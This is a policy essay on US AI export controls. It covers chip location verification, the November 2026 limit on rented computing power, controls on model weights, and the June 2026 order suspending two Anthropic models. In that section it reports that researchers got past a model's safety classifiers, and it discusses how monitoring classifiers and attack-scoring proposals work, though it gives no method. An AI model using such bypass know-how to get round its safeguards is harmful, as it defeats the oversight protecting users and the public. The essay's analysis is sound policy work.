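Some lawmakers want chips to report their own location. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, and a false signal can fool a receiver. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed locating chips by the time a message takes to travel instead.

A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark is:

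distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or the Malaysian state of Johor, but not in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the maximum to 600 kilometres and still rules out China.

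Slow equipment and indirect cables lengthen the exchange, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A 30-millisecond reply could therefore come from a chip in China or from one on a congested network in Johor. Replies to several landmarks can narrow the location to a region, but not to a building.

If someone extracted the key from the chip, the exchange would show only where the key was. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off, so someone would still have to investigate. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip over a network.

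The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. As introduced, it didn't prescribe a verification method, but it gave the industry 180 days from enactment to comply and required sellers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building "kill switches" and backdoors into chips, because hackers could exploit them too. He cited the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to decrypt users' calls, as a warning. That comparison suits a remote off switch better than a location check, since a signed reply discloses roughly where a chip is and gives nobody control over it. Nvidia's commercial worry is stronger, because foreign buyers who distrust Washington may choose another supplier even if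 the check is harmless. The week before Reber's comments, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed its own software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their chips, including their location. The software estimates location partly from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. The software weakens the claim that location checks are impractical, and honest operators can use it to reassure Nvidia or BIS. But installation is optional, and smugglers have no reason to install it.

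### The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

Instead of smuggling chips across a border, a Chinese company can rent the use of them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted direct sales to China. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but renting them out achieved much the same result and seemed to be legal.

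Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for foreign data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese and other restricted companies. National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed the limit:

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
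| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The commonly quoted figure of 750 H100s is therefore slightly low. In practice the limit means 95 servers with eight chips each. At about 10 kilowatts a server, they would draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new limit covers much smaller operations.

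The limit still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. With 750 of these chips running continuously, the same training would take a little over five months. The limit would slow a Chinese developer trying to repeat that training, but might not prevent it. It is much more restrictive for a company that wants to train a larger model or serve millions of users.

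BIS counts data centres together if they are linked, even if the link is only digital. A company that rents out 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore to Chinese customers, and runs the two sites as one pool, is over the limit.

The rule also covers indirect customers. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a licence may be necessary when the data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. A Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners could therefore create a licence requirement by taking on a Chinese client.

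Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems doesn't count, provided the supplier reports it to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products and content, as on shopping sites and social media. The exception doesn't cover software that generates text, images or video, so a Chinese video app could use rented chips to run its feed but not its chatbot. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts the rule itself. The introduction gives existing operators of recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, but the rule exempts them.

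### Knowing the customer's customers

A supplier must obtain customer checks from a data centre, and these must cover both direct and indirect ownership and control, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies avoiding the rule through spin-offs or reorganisation. The H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026) had already required the final recipient in China to screen for unauthorised remote users.

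This gives BIS information that its own staff could not collect. But the information comes from companies that profit from the sale, and several shell companies may separate a Chinese owner from the customer who signs the contract. The presumption against a supplier whose buyer won't answer gives suppliers a reason to get answers, but it works less well when the buyer gives a complete but false one.

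The duty extends beyond chip companies. Katten advises lenders to check a borrower's customers before financing a data centre, and to make breaches of export rules a default under the loan. It advises operators to forbid resale to restricted companies and to reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. If lenders and operators adopt these terms, a data centre could lose its financing before BIS opens a case.

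Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule doesn't define the phrase, but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which could prevent it from getting any more American chips. For a company that must replace its hardware every few years, this may be a stronger threat than a fine that BIS would struggle to collect abroad.

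The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. A chip that stays in the country hasn't been exported, as National Law Review points out, so a Chinese company could still rent American chips there without breaking the rule. American authorities can at least inspect those data centres and question their operators under American law.

### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

When BIS reviews applications under the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, it considers the effect on American security and how well the country's government enforces its own controls and cooperates with American investigators. The Commerce Secretary can extend the requirement to other countries.

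According to National Law Review (2026), the monthly reports that replace a licence for recipients with an American headquarters or parent must list the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will be able to compare these reports with customs records and what it finds on visits.

American companies don't get the same exemption from the data-centre limit. If an American cloud company runs a site in Johor, suppliers can send it chips without a licence under the five-country requirement. But WilmerHale found no exception for data centres that American companies operate, so the company still needs authorisation before it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

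The licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates dates from before November, although Holland & Knight present it as new that month. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the Emirates to the more favoured country group A:5 and gave the country's government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips. The rule kept a licence requirement for other recipients, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*.

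BIS had to name the Emirates separately in the November rule because the rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement with one for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. That requirement excludes countries in A:5, so it would not have covered the Emirates. A&O Shearman note that the separate provision applies only to sales that already needed a licence under the July rule. BIS reviews applications for the Emirates with a presumption of approval, and those for the five high-risk countries case by case. The 12 million TPP limit applies in the Emirates as it does everywhere else abroad.

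### Whether BIS has the power

The three main parts of the rule don't have equally strong legal bases. BIS's legal basis is strongest when it attaches conditions to a new shipment, because the chips are subject to American law and export controls have long depended on what the buyer intends to do with the goods.

Control over chips already abroad is more doubtful. A change of use can require a licence even if the hardware doesn't move and the current owner had no part in the original export. WilmerHale reads this as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because it regulates a service that foreign companies provide. The firm also notes that the 90-day provision doesn't identify which prohibition a licence would lift for the operator.

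Since October 2023 the regulations have required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now says that this requirement always covered data centres where such a company was the only or main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. This claim about the past is the hardest of BIS's claims to defend. BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

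This older test and the new limit cover different cases. If a data centre with 500 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company, that is 6.3 million TPP, about half the new limit. But it is 80 per cent of the site's capacity, so on BIS's reading the supplier already needed a licence. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 2,000 to the same company, that is far over the new limit but passes the older test, because it is only 20 per cent of the site's capacity.

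BIS has a textual argument, since "for" can mean "on behalf of" and the text doesn't require the Chinese company to receive the chips. But BIS told the industry in 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, and it didn't say in the 2023 rule that it was changing that position for rented chips. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Criminal prosecutors would also have to prove that a company broke the law wilfully, which would be difficult when its lawyers could cite BIS's published advice. Civil penalties don't require wilfulness, so companies still face a real risk. Katten recommends that they consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

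The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not by early December, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. BIS's earlier support for the bill counts against the government's position, because an agency has less reason to seek a power it already has. That support isn't conclusive, since officials sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power so that nobody can challenge it in court.

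BIS could also have trouble applying the rule because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The agency will have to define "significant volume", answer the public comments and decide licence applications.

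### What host governments have done

Singapore had started prosecuting before the rule, charging three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The case involved $390 million of transactions. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and ministers said they might contain Nvidia chips. Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so it used its own law against deceiving a seller. This lets it act against smugglers without accepting American jurisdiction, but only if they deceived a supplier.

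In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Running AI chips takes a lot of electricity, so a site that reports thousands of them but uses little power may have left them idle or may no longer have them.

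Malaysia and Singapore want to keep the data-centre investment that American chips bring, and BIS's review policy gives them a reason to show that their controls work. The United States has also warned that it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with Entity List designations and import restrictions. But neither Malaysia nor Singapore has much reason to stop Chinese companies from renting chips lawfully, because those customers help pay for the data centres. Malaysia's permits and Singapore's fraud charges concern the movement of hardware, so limiting rented computing power is left mainly to BIS and the companies that supply the chips.

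## Extending controls to model weights and access to models

A control on model weights can fail through a single leak. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick and takes less than ten minutes to send over a fast office connection. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and every copy works as well as the first, although whoever has a copy still needs chips to run it. By contrast, if smugglers supply a tenth of the restricted chips that a country wants, the control on chips has still kept out the other nine-tenths.

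A developer can also lawfully put weights beyond the reach of export controls by publishing them. The government can't recall the copies afterwards, as it couldn't with the encryption program PGP.

Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access instead. A customer sends a prompt to the servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can cut off this access within hours. The government therefore has the most power over companies that keep their weights secret, and very little over a model that anyone can download.

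### From one mapping program to a limit on weights

BIS began with a very narrow control on AI software. In November 2018 it asked the public about 14 broad fields of emerging technology, including neural networks, computer vision and speech recognition. In January 2020 it controlled one type of program from those fields, software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. A program needed a licence for every destination except Canada if it did four things:

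1. It let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, on the screen.
2. It adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on images with and without the object.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

A seller could easily tell whether a product met this definition, but a programmer could avoid it by leaving out one step. BIS put the software in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent classification.

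The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took the opposite approach. It created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations, whatever their purpose. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. If an H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or almost five months on 20,000 chips. That is about 25 times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. BIS believed that no model had yet reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

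The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models that their developers had trained with less computing power than the largest published model. A company could modify a published model and keep the result secret without a licence, provided the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Suppose the largest published model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations:

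| Model | Training operations | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| The published model | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| A closed model trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, because the published model is larger |
| A closed model trained from scratch | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A closed version of the published model | 1.5 × 10^25 extra | No, because the extra training is under 10 per cent |
| A closed version of the published model | 5 × 10^25 extra | Yes |

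The exemption for smaller closed models applied the foreign availability argument to software. It also meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could loosen the control for everyone by publishing a very large model. Because training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, a company with better methods could build a more capable model with fewer operations and avoid the control.

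Sending the weights of a model above the limit to any country required a licence, and applications for destinations outside the close partners faced a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations, but not for arms-embargoed ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that BIS would impose strict security conditions on weights stored abroad. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that foreign developers had trained on chips or servers subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to India, unless the exception applied.

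These rules formally took effect on 13 January 2025, as GAO notes, but BIS abandoned them before the main compliance date, so no company ever had to follow them. The weights control lapsed in practice along with the chip quotas, which had drawn most of the objections. But it stayed in the regulations, and Pillsbury pointed out that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In February 2026 Commerce circulated a draft replacement on chip exports, then withdrew it on 13 March. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration. The repeal of November 2026 removed both 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule, as Holland & Knight describe.

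### The order of 12 June 2026

Five months before that repeal, the same administration had imposed a broader control on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. They were versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that appeared dangerous.

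Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had proof of a danger. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes a call on which Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged Anthropic to take the model down and work with the government on the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for more time and information and made no commitment. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

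The White House and Anthropic disagree about what the company refused to do. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes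 to take both models down.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic evidently did not agree to withdraw the model when officials asked, but that doesn't mean it refused to repair the safeguards. The claim that it refused comes from Sacks and from officials who had a decision to defend, and Anthropic's sources had just as much reason to present the company as cooperative.

The order, an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

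In theory, American citizens could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A billing or internet address can suggest where a person is, but a French citizen in Chicago counted as a foreign national under the order, as did a Canadian working remotely for an American company. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build an identity check. By about 10 p.m. it had cut off Fable 5 for everyone, and it also suspended Mythos 5. Its other models stayed available.

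### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown examined. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026).

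Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave that fear some factual basis. The order's scope was harder to justify. The military-intelligence provision names particular countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict a Canadian lawyer as much as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a worldwide requirement.

The ECRA provision raises a question of procedure, because the same section of the act sets up an interagency process to identify the technologies that need control. In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to list every authority it relied on and explain how it had evaluated the models (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global,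 2026). He may be right about interim measures, but no court has decided the point.

Both provisions also depend on a model being an item that the EAR cover. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick didn't identify what the models were necessary for. BIS had earlier controlled weights, which a person can copy and send, but it had never treated a whole model as controlled technology.

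Finally, both assume that giving someone access to a model is an export. Suppose a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The prompt goes to a server in the United States, the weights stay there, and a few paragraphs of text come back. The Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether the provider has exported anything. BIS's three opinions on cloud computing, which were still on the agency's website at the end of June, suggest that it has not. The government could answer that some replies, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. That would justify requiring a licence for those replies, but hardly for a summary of a contract. Mayer Brown suggests a similar, narrower reading of the order, that BIS was addressing the models' offensive uses and not claiming power over AI models in general.

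### Anthropic's reply and the security experts' letter

Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way past the safeguards, and that this gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and fair process set out in law.

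After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5 had. This is the company's evidence about its own product, and it answers only part of the government's concern. If the finding is right, the reported method gave attackers little. But the method also showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and a more serious failure might expose the underlying model's abilities. The comparison also does not explain why Mythos 5 should have stayed available. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate worry about Chinese access to Mythos, although it was unclear which organisation had gained access or how. That worry would help explain why the order covered both models.

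On 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. Reported totals rose as more people signed. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported 42 signatures, IAPP reported nearly 80, and SC Media later reported 126. The 126 signatories included at least 26 current and former heads of information security and a former National Security Agency official.

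The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If so, the order deprived defenders of a tool without stopping attackers. The signatories included both opponents and supporters of AI regulation, but they agreed that any restriction should rest on scientific evidence and go no further than public safety required.

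Most of the people who signed the letter could not check the central technical claim. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who had helped renegotiate the intrusion-software controls, believed that she was the only outside expert to have read the research. Anthropic had given it to her to assess before the order. She concluded that nobody could block the behaviour without making the models worse at repairing software. This repeated the main objection to the 2015 intrusion-software rule, that defenders and attackers use the same techniques.

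Some people who worked in security also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos 5 anyway. He thought the letter contradicted itself, and there is some tension in it, because if the models were no better than others, losing them for a few weeks would do defenders little harm. The signatories were more persuasive about Fable 5, because far more people could use it and its safeguards limited what attackers could do.

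Others asked why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular. The order doesn't show whether it was. Commerce could have answered the suspicion by explaining publicly what threat it saw and what steps would remove it, but it sent the letter privately, and the public couldn't read it until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

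### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, was building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases when it lost access along with everyone else. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. As a customer, Legion was in some ways a better plaintiff than Anthropic, which was negotiating with the department it would have had to sue. Legion could also show a direct loss, because the government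 had stopped a service it had a contract for.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government may have had good evidence that it kept secret, but it never had to show any to a judge.

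### What ended the order

Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the order. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore became available again first, even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials were judging the risk by who could use it. Its first users were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure.

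On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order completely. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to the notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records the order as in force from 12 to 30 June.

Four things could have persuaded the government to withdraw it:

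- **A technical fix.** Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model. The fix gave officials what Sacks said they had wanted from the start. It can't explain the exemption for Mythos 5, because the reported gap was in Fable 5's safeguards.
- **Government testing.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that its researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards too, testing may have reassured officials as much as the new classifier did. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view.
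- **Negotiation.** Lutnick's letter of 26 June credits Anthropic's engagement with "significant progress" and cites its commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic later promised officials earlier access to powerful models, prompt warnings about serious gaps in safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.
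- **Outside pressure.** The open letter came 12 days before the partial exemption, and the lawsuit only three. Neither Lutnick's published reasons nor Anthropic's account credits them with the result.

Negotiation is the best-supported explanation, because documents from both sides describe it and it can explain both steps. The fix and the tests gave the two sides something to agree on. Pressure may still have hastened the outcome. Officials rarely admit to giving in to critics, and the government had a reason to settle before a judge examined its legal grounds. But the talks had begun eight days before Legion sued, and the first exemption did not help Legion.

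The settlement made things worse for users, because Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If the company is also right that the original behaviour was harmless, users gave up some useful help mainly to restore the government's confidence.

### A rule, a letter, a test or a statute

| Tool | Speed | Openness | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
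| Public rule | Usually months to write; can take effect on publication | Anyone can read it and usually comment | Fairly strong for sending weights abroad, doubtful for access |
| Private letter | Hours | Secret unless the company or the press discloses it | Established for shipments to particular buyers, untested for access to models |
| Voluntary testing | Can begin before release | The parties decide what to publish | Needs no new power, but a company can refuse |
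| Statute | Often years | Congress debates and votes in public | Strongest, within constitutional limits |

A letter is most useful when a delay would do irreversible harm. If a company were about to send dangerous weights abroad, officials would have no time to write a rule. Access is less urgent because a developer can withdraw it at any time, though an attacker might do serious damage in the meantime. The government could issue an order on access first and publish its reasons soon afterwards without losing much.

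Voluntary testing did not prevent the dispute in June. Anthropic says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. They had no agreed standard for how serious a failure must be before a developer withdraws a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores an attack method by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the June method would score low on the first measure. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models whose failures it would rate, and officials don't have to accept their scores.

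Testing is also less voluntary when a company knows a letter may follow. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. No statute required it to ask for approval, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown, the developer called the limited release a short-term step.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in the 0Y521 category, as it did for the mapping software in 2020. That would be faster than an ordinary permanent classification and would give every developer the same limit. BIS would have to define in technical terms which models are dangerous enough to control. It could set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, which is easy to apply but a poor measure of ability. A test of hacking skill would measure the danger more directly,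 but the result would depend on who ran the test and how hard they tried.

Congress could strengthen any later control on access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill would not specify which models are dangerous enough to need a licence.

### The rules for models since June

As of 4 December 2026, neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a special export licence, and BIS had no separate classification for model weights. The general rules still applied to unpublished weights, so a company could need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, an organisation on the Entity List or a military-intelligence user.

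The November 2026 limit on rented computing power also indirectly restricts some access to models. It covers computing used to supply models to Chinese and other restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre in Johor that uses more than 12 million TPP to run a model for Chinese companies may therefore need a licence, even though the model itself does not.

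In November, BIS also gained the power to tell companies, individually or through a published rule, that they need a licence to export specified items to certain people or destinations, according to WilmerHale. The power is part of a rule about chips and data centres, so it doesn't clearly cover a model like Fable 5.

Anthropic's promises to the government are voluntary, and it has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick ended the order because he judged that the risk had changed, and he didn't concede that Commerce lacked the power to issue it. If the department sends another developer a similar letter, that company will face the same unanswered legal questions, probably with only hours to decide whether to comply.

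## Pressure from researchers, employees and the public

Researchers, employees and voters can make a control easier or harder to keep, although they can't grant or refuse a licence. Officials need experts to tell them whether a limit will work, companies need engineers who are hard to replace, and voters elect the Congress that writes the law. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) studied campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019 and concluded that their successes had depended mainly on a shared culture and on the shortage of people with their skills.

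### What makes the pressure work

Experts persuade governments most easily when an issue is new and uncertain, and when they can reach decision-makers and have data that officials respect. It also helps if they speak early and mostly agree with one another. Nearly all of these conditions held in 2015, when security researchers objected to the intrusion-software rule. BIS had only proposed the rule, and the researchers could show which ordinary tasks it would cover.

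Employees have bargaining power when a dispute would hurt their employer more than it would hurt them. At the time of Belfield's study, an AI specialist with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public. Belfield also expected universities to train more specialists, which would reduce the bargaining power of existing ones unless demand grew as fast.

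Researchers also have power over journals and conferences, because they choose where to submit their papers and they review one another's work, usually unpaid. A journal or conference that loses their goodwill soon has trouble operating.

These kinds of pressure work best against rules that need researchers' cooperation. Journals need reviewers to check papers, for example, while customs officers can stop a shipment of chips without researchers' help. Belfield argues that when a change in military AI needs the consent of the government, managers and employees, the employees can block it by refusing but have much less power to bring it about. Foreign researchers who protest take an added risk, because the government decides whether they may stay in the country.

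### The right to publish unclassified research

The exemption for fundamental research grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s that extended well beyond cryptography. In February 1980 the Commerce Department warned the organisers of a conference on computer memory in Santa Barbara, California, that presenting papers to Soviet-bloc scientists might require an export licence. The organisers withdrew the scientists' invitations. A year later, the presidents of five leading universities wrote to three cabinet secretaries, objecting that officials were applying hardware export rules to teaching and research. In August 1982, after the Defense Department objected, authors withdrew about 100 unclassified papers from an optics meeting in San Diego.

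That September, a National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported on how much the Soviet Union was gaining from American science. It concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology, but that universities and open publication had contributed little of it. The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

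1. It was developing rapidly, with a short time between basic science and application.
2. It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

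The fourth condition applied the foreign availability argument to knowledge.

The Defense Department considered contract terms that would let it restrict papers from "sensitive" but unclassified projects it funded. In 1984 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT said their universities would refuse such contracts. The threat was serious because the department wanted their research.

On 21 September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. It required the government to classify federally funded fundamental research if it wanted to control it, and to leave unclassified results unrestricted as far as possible. The panel had given officials a security argument for openness, and the universities had shown that the government would lose some of its best researchers if it imposed restrictions.

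The directive still permits restrictions under statutes, including export control laws, and a later president could withdraw it. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that it remained in force.

Academics had to defend their position again in 2005. The EAR defined technology for the "use" of a product as information on its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, and the Commerce Department's inspector general wanted to replace "and" with "or". A professor who taught a Chinese student to operate a controlled instrument might then have needed a licence, even if the student learned nothing about repairing it. The inspector general wanted BIS to consider a person's country of birth as well as citizenship. Universities objected to the cost of checking equipment and nationalities in every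 laboratory. BIS received more than 300 comments and withdrew the proposal in May 2006.

### The IEEE and NeurIPS disputes

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The IEEE, the engineering society that Meyer had warned in 1977, then stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals, though they could still submit papers and attend conferences. The IEEE probably feared that sending Huawei an unpublished manuscript would count as an export.

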